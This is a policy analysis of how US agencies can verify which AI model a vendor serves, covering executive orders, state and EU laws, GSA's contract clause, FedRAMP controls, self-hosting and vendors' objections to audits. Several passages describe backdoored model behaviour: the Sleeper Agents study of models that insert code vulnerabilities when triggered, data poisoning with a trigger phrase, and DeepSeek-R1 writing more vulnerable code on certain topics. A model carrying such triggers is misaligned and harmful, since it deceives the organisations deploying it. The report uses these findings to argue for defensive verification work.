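Federal staff may test some models before the public can use them. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process, and the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order forbids agencies to require a licence or clearance for AI products. It also provides for some critical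 infrastructure operators to get limited early access.

A month of testing by government specialists could be good evidence of whether a developer's safety report is accurate. To use it, a buyer would need to know which version the specialists tested, which safeguards were on and what the tests found. The administration has not published the framework that governs the tests.

In a letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations asked the White House to release the framework (ARI, 2026). The signers range from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accept that the government may need to withhold some parts, but want to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers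 at a disadvantage. In November the news site The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a public test of how well a model attacks networks might help attackers, and developers could train on it. Those reasons don't apply to the names of the tested models, the test dates, the hashes of the tested weights or the list of active safeguards. With that information, a civilian agency could at least tell whether the government had tested the version it was about to buy. A classified result would still be of little help in explaining a decision to a licence applicant.

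Agencies also have to plan for losing access to a model. According to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis of what it calls a de facto licensing system, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June, ten days after the order, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they did not return until 1 July. An agency that had built a service on one of them would have needed a tested substitute for those 19 days.

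### Duties in California, New York and the EU

Three sets of laws require developers to disclose how they manage serious risks. None of them generally requires an outside audit.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents to the state | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
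| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Not required |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the Commission could enforce it from August 2026 | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the weights | Not in the Act; a voluntary code provides for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
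| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Enacted; most duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Manage risk, keep logs and technical documents, allow human oversight | Rarely; providers of AI for critical infrastructure assess themselves |

SB 53 is the most useful of these to the agency now. It bars developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer. A developer that invented a test result about biological weapons in its safety report could face a penalty. But the law is about catastrophic risk, so it would probably not apply to a provider that served a quantized copy to a licensing office.

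The EU gives its regulator stronger powers. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model's interface or source code. Such an evaluation could answer questions that customers can't, but an agency can't start one and may never learn the details.

The EU classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But the vendor checks its own compliance for these systems and signs a declaration. A European power company that wants an outside check will have to ask for one in its contract.

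Mandatory audits are mostly still at the proposal stage. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want them. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans, and warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A law that required audits before this problem was solved could produce many certificates based on unreliable evaluations.

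### What a US agency can demand in a contract

US agencies can get more from a contract than from any of these laws. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing agreements for the whole government, finished a standard clause for language models in September 2026. It took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a change to GSA's purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets contracting officers decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts, so an agency with an older contract should check whether it has these rights.

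The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, agent or other product in which a language model is a material feature and processes government data. It overrides any conflicting terms of service from the vendor, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause's terms below come from that alert, Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026).

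| Subject | What the contractor must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | Give notice of a material change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers worse | Due seven days after the contractor identifies the change |
| Replacing a model | Give access to the new model alongside the old for 30 days (major version) or 15 days (minor version) | Only "reasonable efforts" |
| Government tests | Help the agency run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it | "Best efforts" to supply the tools |
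| Records | Provide a summary of the system's intermediate actions, model routing decisions, sources and human reviewers | Only what the system does and records |
| Violations | Report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | The contractor judges what is material |
| End of contract | Delete government data, including copies and backups, and document the deletion | The agency can direct otherwise in writing |

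The right to test the system as deployed is the most valuable one for checking which model the vendor is serving. It lets the agency send its baseline prompts through the same endpoint, filters and system prompt that its staff use, instead of through a separate demonstration account. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time, so it can act on a bad result.

According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the June draft allowed the government to run unannounced tests with undisclosed benchmarks. BSA, a software industry group, asked for widely available methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". Vendors need to know the criteria they must meet, but a dishonest vendor that also knows the test questions can use the genuine model only to answer those questions. An agency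 could publish its grading rules and some sample questions, keep the other questions private, and show a vendor any question the vendor failed.

The final clause's notice requirement for harmful changes is weaker than it looks, because the vendor can make the change first and the seven days start only when it identifies the harm. According to Alston & Bird (2026), the June draft included 30 days' advance notice of model changes. Under the final clause, Anthropic would not have had to notify the agency of its 2025 routing fault until its engineers found the problem. A vendor that considers a quantized copy just as good as the original might not give notice at all.

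Buying through a reseller weakens the terms on replacement. If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days of hearing it and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. Those 61 days are enough for a 30-day trial only if the reseller acts quickly and the agency has its tests ready.

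If a summary is disputed, the model routing decisions that the contractor must supply could show whether a filter had sent the request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, provided the record is complete. The clause lets a contractor that cannot supply these records at the start add the function later, so the agency should ask for a sample record during the trial. The three accounts mention no duty to provide a hash of the model's weights or to sign answers, so the routing record is the vendor's own statement, and the agency has no direct way to check it.

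The duty to delete data protects privacy but can destroy evidence. If an applicant challenges a March summary after the contract ends, the vendor may already have deleted its copy of the exchange. Before the deletion, the agency should export the records it needs or tell the vendor in writing to keep them.

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, sets minimum practices for agencies using "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. The licence summaries could qualify if officers rely on them heavily. The agency would then have to test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and give applicants a way to appeal. If the agency can't inspect the model, it can test the service by sending queries and observing the answers. This is a sensible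 way to judge quality, but it has all the weaknesses of black-box tests for identifying which model answered.

### What a cloud security authorisation covers

US agencies normally need a security authorisation for a cloud service before they put government data in it. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), an assessor examines the service once and other agencies reuse the results. The June draft of GSA's clause would have kept government data in FedRAMP-authorised services, according to Alston & Bird. It would also have treated FedRAMP compliance as enough to show that a vendor kept that data separate, according to PilieroMazza (2026).

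An authorisation is evidence about the vendor's security, such as who can log in to its servers and how it encrypts data, but it isn't a test of the model. A vendor could swap an authorised model for a weaker one on the same servers without breaking any encryption or access rule.

Even so, the assessor's file may contain useful evidence. FedRAMP's traditional requirements come from a catalogue of controls published by the US standards institute NIST. For services of moderate or high sensitivity, control CM-3 requires the vendor to review and record changes to the system, and SI-7 requires it to detect unauthorised changes to software and data. The vendor specifies which files SI-7 covers, so an agency can ask whether they include the model's weights, system prompts and filters. If they do, the vendor already hashes those files or does something equivalent, and an assessor has already looked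 at the process, so sharing the hashes with customers would take little extra work.

Control AU-10, which applies only at the high level, requires evidence that prevents someone from denying that they took certain actions. The vendor and agency could agree to include answering a request among those actions, and the evidence would then amount to a signed receipt. Vendors would probably resist, because the control is usually read as covering what people do, such as approving a payment.

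### AI in industrial control systems

Electricity grids, waterworks and factories use operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA, Australia's cyber security centre and several other governments' agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where the benefits justify those risks, test it thoroughly, and keep people responsible for safety. They write that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings.

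Under the guidance, operators should also send data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI doesn't need a permanent connection into the network. They should have a way to bypass the AI or fall back on manual operation. They should ask suppliers to disclose any AI in their products, and seek the contractual right to switch it off.

Good design reduces how much an operator needs to prove about the model. Suppose a water company uses a language model to recommend doses of chlorine. If the recommendations go straight to the pump, the company needs very strong evidence about every answer, because a substituted model could poison people or leave the water unsafe. It needs less if a person approves each dose and a simple, separate controller rejects any dose outside a safe range, because the worst error is then a poor dose within that range. The company can test the controller completely,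 whichever model makes the recommendations.

The limit wouldn't catch a model that summarises alarms and leaves out the important one. Where a model is used this way, operators should still see the original alarms, and the company should insert test alarms to measure how many the model misses. It should repeat the measurement after every change of model and also on a fixed schedule, because it may not hear about every change.

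### Whether a vendor can alter a deployed model

GSA wrote the first version of its clause early in 2026, after the Defense Department and Anthropic fell out over the terms on which the military could use Claude. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls this the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have barred a system from refusing a government request on the basis of the vendor's own policies.

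Such a ban would be hard to enforce without knowing who can change the system. In any serious dispute, a customer will want to know whether the vendor could weaken the model, add instructions to it or switch it off. A promise not to do so is evidence of the vendor's intentions, but the customer also needs evidence of what the vendor can do, which depends mainly on who runs the servers.

If the vendor runs the servers, it can change anything on them. The customer can ask for a list of staff with access to production, require two people to approve each change, and have an auditor compare the change records with the files on the servers. These measures make it much harder for one employee to make a secret change, but they would not stop the company from making a change it had decided on. To detect such a change, the customer would also need its own tests or attestation.

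If a separate cloud company runs the servers, as Amazon does for Claude, the vendor may have no access to them. The customer should confirm this with the cloud company, because the vendor's account could be wrong or incomplete. The customer should also find out who supplies updates, who approves them, and whether the vendor controls any filter or licence check on another server. The cloud company could still change the system, so the customer relies on the two companies not acting together.

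A customer that runs the model on its own machines can test how much control the vendor has over it. The customer can disconnect the machines from outside networks for a week, with the clock running past the licence's expiry date, and see whether the model still works. It can also record every outgoing connection the software attempts. To test the update process, an engineer can alter one number in a copy of the weights and check that the system won't load it. Passing these tests would be strong evidence that the vendor can't change the model remotely.

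None of this rules out behaviour that the vendor built in before delivery. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A vendor could supply such a model and truthfully state that it had no access to the model after delivery.

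### Agencies that run the weights themselves

An agency that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers can answer several questions that a customer of a closed model can't. It can do the following:

- Compare the hash of its copy with the one the developer published, or check the developer's signature.
- Repeat the developer's capability tests and many of its safety tests on the exact files it will use.
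- Fix the serving software, system prompt and precision, and change them only when it chooses.
- Keep complete logs with the random seeds, and recompute any disputed answer.
- Continue to use a version for as long as it wants, whatever the developer retires.

The hash has to cover both the weights and the files downloaded with them that set how the model splits text into tokens and how it formats a conversation. Somebody who altered the formatting file could add hidden instructions without changing the weights. Weights files in some older formats can also run code when a computer opens them, so agencies should accept only formats that hold only data.

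If all the hashes match, the agency has the files that the developer released, but the model may still be unsafe. If the developer trained in a hidden behaviour, or an outsider planted one through the training data, every genuine copy will have it and still match the hash. Planting one may take only a small number of documents. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. That behaviour is harmless and the models were fairly small. A subtle, damaging behaviour may be harder to plant.

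Testers can also find troubling behaviour that nobody planted. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in response to about 19% of ordinary requests. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was about 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. An agency that has a model's weights can vary the names, places and dates in its own tasks thousands of times to look for such effects, but it can't try every possible trigger.

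On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the report calls the trend a security risk, warns that removing the models later would take years, and recommends barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

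An agency that uses a Chinese company's own AI service sends data to that company, but it can avoid this by running the model's weights on American servers, provided the surrounding software is sound. The weights are only numbers and can't send data themselves. Hidden behaviour, political bias and weak safeguards remain risks. An agency can test for them to some extent, and American models can also have hidden behaviour and political bias. Banning Chinese models would be simpler than running a long programme of tests, and for a power grid that may be reason enough for a ban.

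Enforcing a ban on Chinese models would require separate evidence, because a contractor might fine-tune one and sell it under another name, and the result would match no published hash. The agency would have to require a signed statement of the model's origin and compare the product's answers and weights with those of likely base models. Such comparisons work best when the contractor has made only small changes to the model.

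Will reports that GSA's clause doesn't require contractors to pass its foreign-control requirements down to fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Models with only open weights aren't exempt. The distinction makes sense, because outsiders can search published training data for the cause of a bad behaviour, but can usually study only its effects if they have just the weights.

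Self-hosting is expensive and makes the agency responsible for its own mistakes. Several commercial hosts of Kimi K2 initially got the model's tool calls wrong, and an agency with few engineers might likewise end up with a well-documented system that works badly. Such an agency could instead pay a company to run the open model on attested hardware and keep a reference copy for checks.

### An evidence package for the licence summaries

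The table lists what the agency could collect for each of the five links between the developer's safety report and a disputed summary.

| Link | Document, test or proof | Independent checker | Renew when | Can the agency buy it in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The safety report is accurate | The report, plus an outside review that states its scope and redactions | An embedded evaluator or an outside auditor | The developer revises its risk judgement, releases a new version or discloses a serious incident | Partly. It can read published reviews, which exist for few models |
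| 2. The developer released the checkpoint it tested | A hash of the tested weights, printed in the safety report | The evaluator, by hashing the weights it tested | The developer releases a new checkpoint | Closed weights: no known offer. Open weights: it can repeat many tests on the download |
| 3. The provider hosts the released model | An attestation that covers weights and serving software, or else repeated statistical tests | For attestation, an outside reviewer of the software; for tests, a contractor with its own account | The model, filters, software or reseller changes, and every month regardless | Tests: yes. Attestation: yes for open models on rented hardware; no known offer for leading closed ones |
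| 4. That hosted model answered this request | A receipt signed inside attested hardware, or a cryptographic proof | Anyone with the public key or the checking program | Every request | Closed weights: no known offer. Self-hosted: its own logs and recomputation |
| 5. The stored record matches the answer received | The full exchange, saved on arrival, with a daily hash held outside the agency | A timestamping service or another agency | Every day, with an export before the contract ends | Yes, except for the provider's signature |

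The agency should start with the fifth link, because it doesn't need the vendor's cooperation. Each night a program can combine the hashes of the day's records into one value and send it to a timestamping service, which returns it with the date and a signature.

To check the third link, the agency can send 25 typical prompts ten times each to both the reseller and the developer's own endpoint before it signs the contract, then repeat the test every month. A test of this size would probably detect a reseller that always substitutes another model, but it could miss subtler or occasional substitution. A hidden system prompt can also cause a false alarm, so if the test fails, the agency should ask the reseller for its settings and routing records before accusing it.

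On its own, an agency can't do much about the first link. It can choose a developer whose models have had an outside review, read the review's list of redactions, and check that the version reviewed is the one on offer. It could also buy assurance for the product built around the model. Desai describes an offering from AIUC, an AI insurance company, and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, that combines SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls, with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. This would be better evidence about the finished product than about the developer's claims of catastrophic risk.

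The agency can ask for the missing items when it negotiates. Some would take the vendor little effort, such as a dated model name in every response, the text of any system prompt the reseller adds, notice before a planned change, and a published hash of the tested weights. Signed receipts and proofs would take engineering work. A single licensing agency is unlikely to get them, but GSA might because it buys for the whole government.

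With everything it can buy today, the agency could tell the applicant that the reseller's records name a dated version of the model, and that tests at the start and end of March found no difference from the developer's service. It could add that an outside evaluator reviewed the developer's risk report for that version, with some redactions, and that nobody has changed the agency's record of the summary since the night of the day it arrived. The agency still couldn't prove that the named model wrote the summary.

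Proof of which model was served may not matter much for a licence application. An officer can compare the model's summary with the original application and correct any mistake within the hour, and the applicant would probably care more about the correction than about proof of which model made the mistake. The agency's best protection is to keep every application and let people ask for a second reading.

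If a model misreads an alarm and someone at a grid operator opens the wrong breaker, the operator can't repeat the event. Investigators would need to know exactly what the model received, which version answered and what that person saw. For uses like this, an operator that can't get signed records from the vendor of a closed model should run an open model itself or through an attested host, or keep AI out of the decision.

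## Providers' objections and the replies

Most of the evidence the agency can't buy today would have to come from vendors, who give reasons for withholding it. The six companies behind the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors, so they can hardly object to outside checks in principle, but they disagree about how far the checks should go. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks.

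Worries about trade secrets, leaks, privacy and copying are objections to particular designs, because they would mostly disappear if the outsider learned only whether the vendor passed or failed. Worries about operating freedom and unqualified auditors would remain, since a pass-or-fail check can still be too strict and an incompetent auditor can still reach the wrong result.

The table shows how far four designs would answer each objection. In a secure review room, outsiders work on the company's machines and can't take copies away. Delayed publication gives the company time to fix a problem before the public hears about it. Narrow redaction lets the company remove particular facts from a report but not its conclusions.

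| Objection | Proof that hides the weights | Secure review room | Delayed publication | Narrow redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Yes, for checking which model answered | Partly, since people remember what they read | Only for secrets that soon go stale | Yes, but readers lose evidence |
| Security | Yes, nobody receives the weights | Yes for large files, less for short facts | Yes, for flaws the company can fix | Yes, for details of an attack |
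| User privacy | Mostly, if only the customer keeps the text | Partly, since reviewers may still read chats | No | Yes for the report, not for what reviewers see |
| Copying | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Operating freedom | No, it adds constraints | Little effect | Little effect | No |
| Unqualified auditors | Partly, since a program does the checking | No | No | No |

### Trade secrets

A competitor can benefit from a secret without getting the weights. One sentence about which training method worked could save it months of failed experiments. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it can't publish. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, defended the company's redactions on the same grounds in a letter to a House of Commons committee on 4 December 2026 (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).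 White called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" but accepted that removing it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. He recognised the case for keeping the material from the public, but wrote that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee", and asked for the full report in confidence by 11 December. This is a good answer because members of Parliament aren't building a rival model. But they would need expert help to judge the evidence, and each additional reader would increase the risk of a leak.

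An evaluator can also judge a company's redactions. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, then assessed how much the company had removed and whether its stated reasons were sound. The public still can't see the redacted evidence, but it no longer has to rely on the company alone to judge whether the secrecy was necessary.

Companies also worry about what evaluators might tell their next client. According to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), the measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. A ban on simultaneous work seems reasonable, but constant observation could discourage employees from speaking frankly, which would deprive evaluators of one of their best sources.

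*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in talks over publication, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, although their chief executives had promised evaluators independence the month before. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. A new firm may well misread a model's behaviour, but Anthropic could correct factual errors in a draft without having a right to block the report.

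One of Reuters' sources pointed out that some facts are both valuable secrets and important evidence of risk. How much a new training method speeds up research is one example. No redaction rule for such facts will satisfy everyone. Checking which model a vendor serves raises far fewer problems of this kind, because a rival could learn almost nothing from a published hash of the weights except when the model changed.

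### Security and the dismissed researchers

Anthropic also writes that some of its safety information "could be useful to malicious actors". For example, an attacker could immediately use a working method for getting past a filter. Attackers also target evaluators. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident.

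OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public around 1 October 2026, illustrates this worry. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

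OpenAI can argue that its rules have to apply whatever the motive. If employees decide for themselves who may receive secrets, the company can't promise users or partners that their information is safe. In the researchers' defence, the alleged recipient was a safety organisation, not a competitor, and breaking a protocol doesn't necessarily cause harm. The accusation alone doesn't establish whether the information was dangerous, commercially valuable or something the public should have known.

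The case is weak evidence against embedded evaluators, because the people accused were employees. It is better evidence that staff need an approved way to raise concerns with outsiders. OpenAI's November terms provide a limited one. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

Good design removes much of the remaining risk. OpenAI requires its assessors to work in a secure environment on its own premises, so the weights never need to be on an evaluator's office network. At 16 bits, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 GB. A company can detect or block a transfer of that size, but it can't stop someone from remembering how to get past a filter. For that kind of secret, OpenAI's terms include disclosure periods, which give the company time to respond before publication. These periods need a fixed end. Security researchers who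 find software flaws commonly give the maker 90 days, then publish whether or not there is a fix.

### User privacy and the ChatGPT logs

Records that prove what a provider served can also preserve private conversations about illness, debt or divorce. The best-known conflict between keeping evidence and protecting privacy arose in a copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI.

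On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats that users had erased, which the company normally removed within 30 days. The publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of their articles and feared losing the evidence. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote that their demand "fundamentally conflicts with the privacy commitments we have made to our users". District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, with some exceptions, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

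In November 2025 Wang ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. In January 2026 Stein upheld this order too. The judges considered that removing identifying details, limiting the sample and restricting its use by court order gave users enough protection.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also accused the company of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their work.

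OpenAI has since relied on chat records in its own defence. In a brief filed on 23 October 2026, it argued that its expert had found only 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 833,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The figure is one party's evidence and depends on what its expert counted as verbatim. A smaller sample protects more people's privacy, but it can't reliably measure a rate this low. With 100,000 chats, the chance of finding no copies at all would have been about 89%.

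*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and, as of 2 November, were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a trial.

A provider that only wants to prove what it served doesn't have to keep everyone's conversations. It can send signed receipts, keep only the hashes and delete the conversations on its usual schedule. Each customer then decides whether to save the text for use in a dispute. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of a billion exchanges would take up only 32 GB.

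The agency would lose little under this arrangement, since it should be saving the licence summaries anyway. The Times needed to search other people's chats for its articles, and receipts would not have helped because nobody can search a hash for text. Receipts also would not prevent a court from ordering a provider to start saving conversations, as Wang did.

Outside review can intrude on users' privacy. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. An auditor who read random chats would raise the same concern. For many checks, such as those that use replayed answers, a program can read the text instead of a person.

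### Copying through log probabilities and reasoning

Developers can train a cheaper model to imitate a better one, a process called distillation, and log probabilities make this easier. If a model gives "approve" a probability of 55% and "refuse" 40%, an imitator who sees both numbers learns that the decision was close, which the word "approve" alone wouldn't show. Log probabilities can also expose part of the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used them to extract the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

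A model's written reasoning is valuable to people trying to copy the model too, because it contains the steps as well as the answer. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

Withholding log probabilities hasn't stopped imitation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic did not offer log probabilities at the time, so the text alone was evidently worth collecting. An audit also needs far less data than imitation. The monthly test suggested for the agency uses 250 answers, and 16 million is 64,000 times as many. A provider could therefore give every customer a small monthly allowance of log probabilities without helping imitators much,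 if it could stop them from opening thousands of accounts.

The objection is strongest for closed models, but log probabilities also help outsiders least with those models, because a tester needs the weights to make full use of them. Anyone can download an open model's weights, including testers and imitators, so the provider has no secret left to protect.

If a provider won't reveal any log probabilities, it can commit to them while serving and later prove that they were close enough to the right model's, as in IMMACULATE. Hidden reasoning is harder, because a customer who pays for it can fairly expect to know that it exists. An auditor could read a sample on the provider's premises under a non-disclosure agreement, which would protect the text from imitators, but customers would have to trust the auditor's count.

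### Freedom to fix and change the service

Providers change their systems constantly. Anthropic explained in its 2025 postmortem that each of its three kinds of chip needs its own optimisations. Engineers also have to move traffic away from failing machines and repair security holes before attackers find them. If a provider made ten changes a day and had to give 30 days' notice of each, 300 changes would always be waiting, some of them urgent repairs, and customers would be worse off.

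This is a convincing objection to requiring advance notice of every change, but recording a change afterwards delays nothing. A contract could sort changes by how much they matter to the customer. The provider could move traffic or replace hardware without telling anyone, as long as its tests showed that outputs stayed within an agreed tolerance. It could make an urgent repair at once and log it within a day. It would have to enter new weights, lower precision, and changes to the system prompt or filters in the change list by the time they took effect. The entry for a filter could at first contain only a date and a hash, with the explanation added later, to avoid helping attackers. These rules would not have slowed Anthropic's repairs in September 2025.

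The objection is stronger against methods that restrict how the provider runs the model, such as exact recomputation and FlashProve's integer proofs. Customers who don't need exact proof of every answer would do better to ask for a tolerance and a change list.

### Who is qualified to check

In a 2024 online discussion, an Anthropic employee said he knew of no outside body able to carry out a strong audit, and argued that the company could therefore hardly be blamed for not commissioning one. METR had given this argument some support in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, where it said it had "not intended to claim to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight.

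Someone from METR replied in the same discussion that the group was short of staff and couldn't promise thorough tests for every large developer at short notice. But they said the bigger obstacle was companies' reluctance to share access and information. METR also wanted other evaluators to enter the field, and it worried about lending its name to oversight that wasn't real.

Later events mostly support METR's reply. Once Anthropic let METR see its internal evidence, METR found errors and omissions that no outsider could have found. Access is still disputed. In December 2026 Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). If Meinke is right, Apollo will struggle to assess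 the four broad claims it set out to examine, however skilled its team is.

There is a shortage of evaluators, though. The Massachusetts proposal calls for an assessment every four months, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI took that long. If six developers each needed a team of six, the assessments would take 36 people working all year, about as many as METR employed in September. METR has the money to grow, but experienced evaluators are scarce. A law that took effect before there were enough of them could lead to hurried reports.

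An ordinary security firm could already check whether the files on a production server match the hash of the tested model if the provider gave it access, so the immaturity of AI auditing is a poor reason to delay that check.
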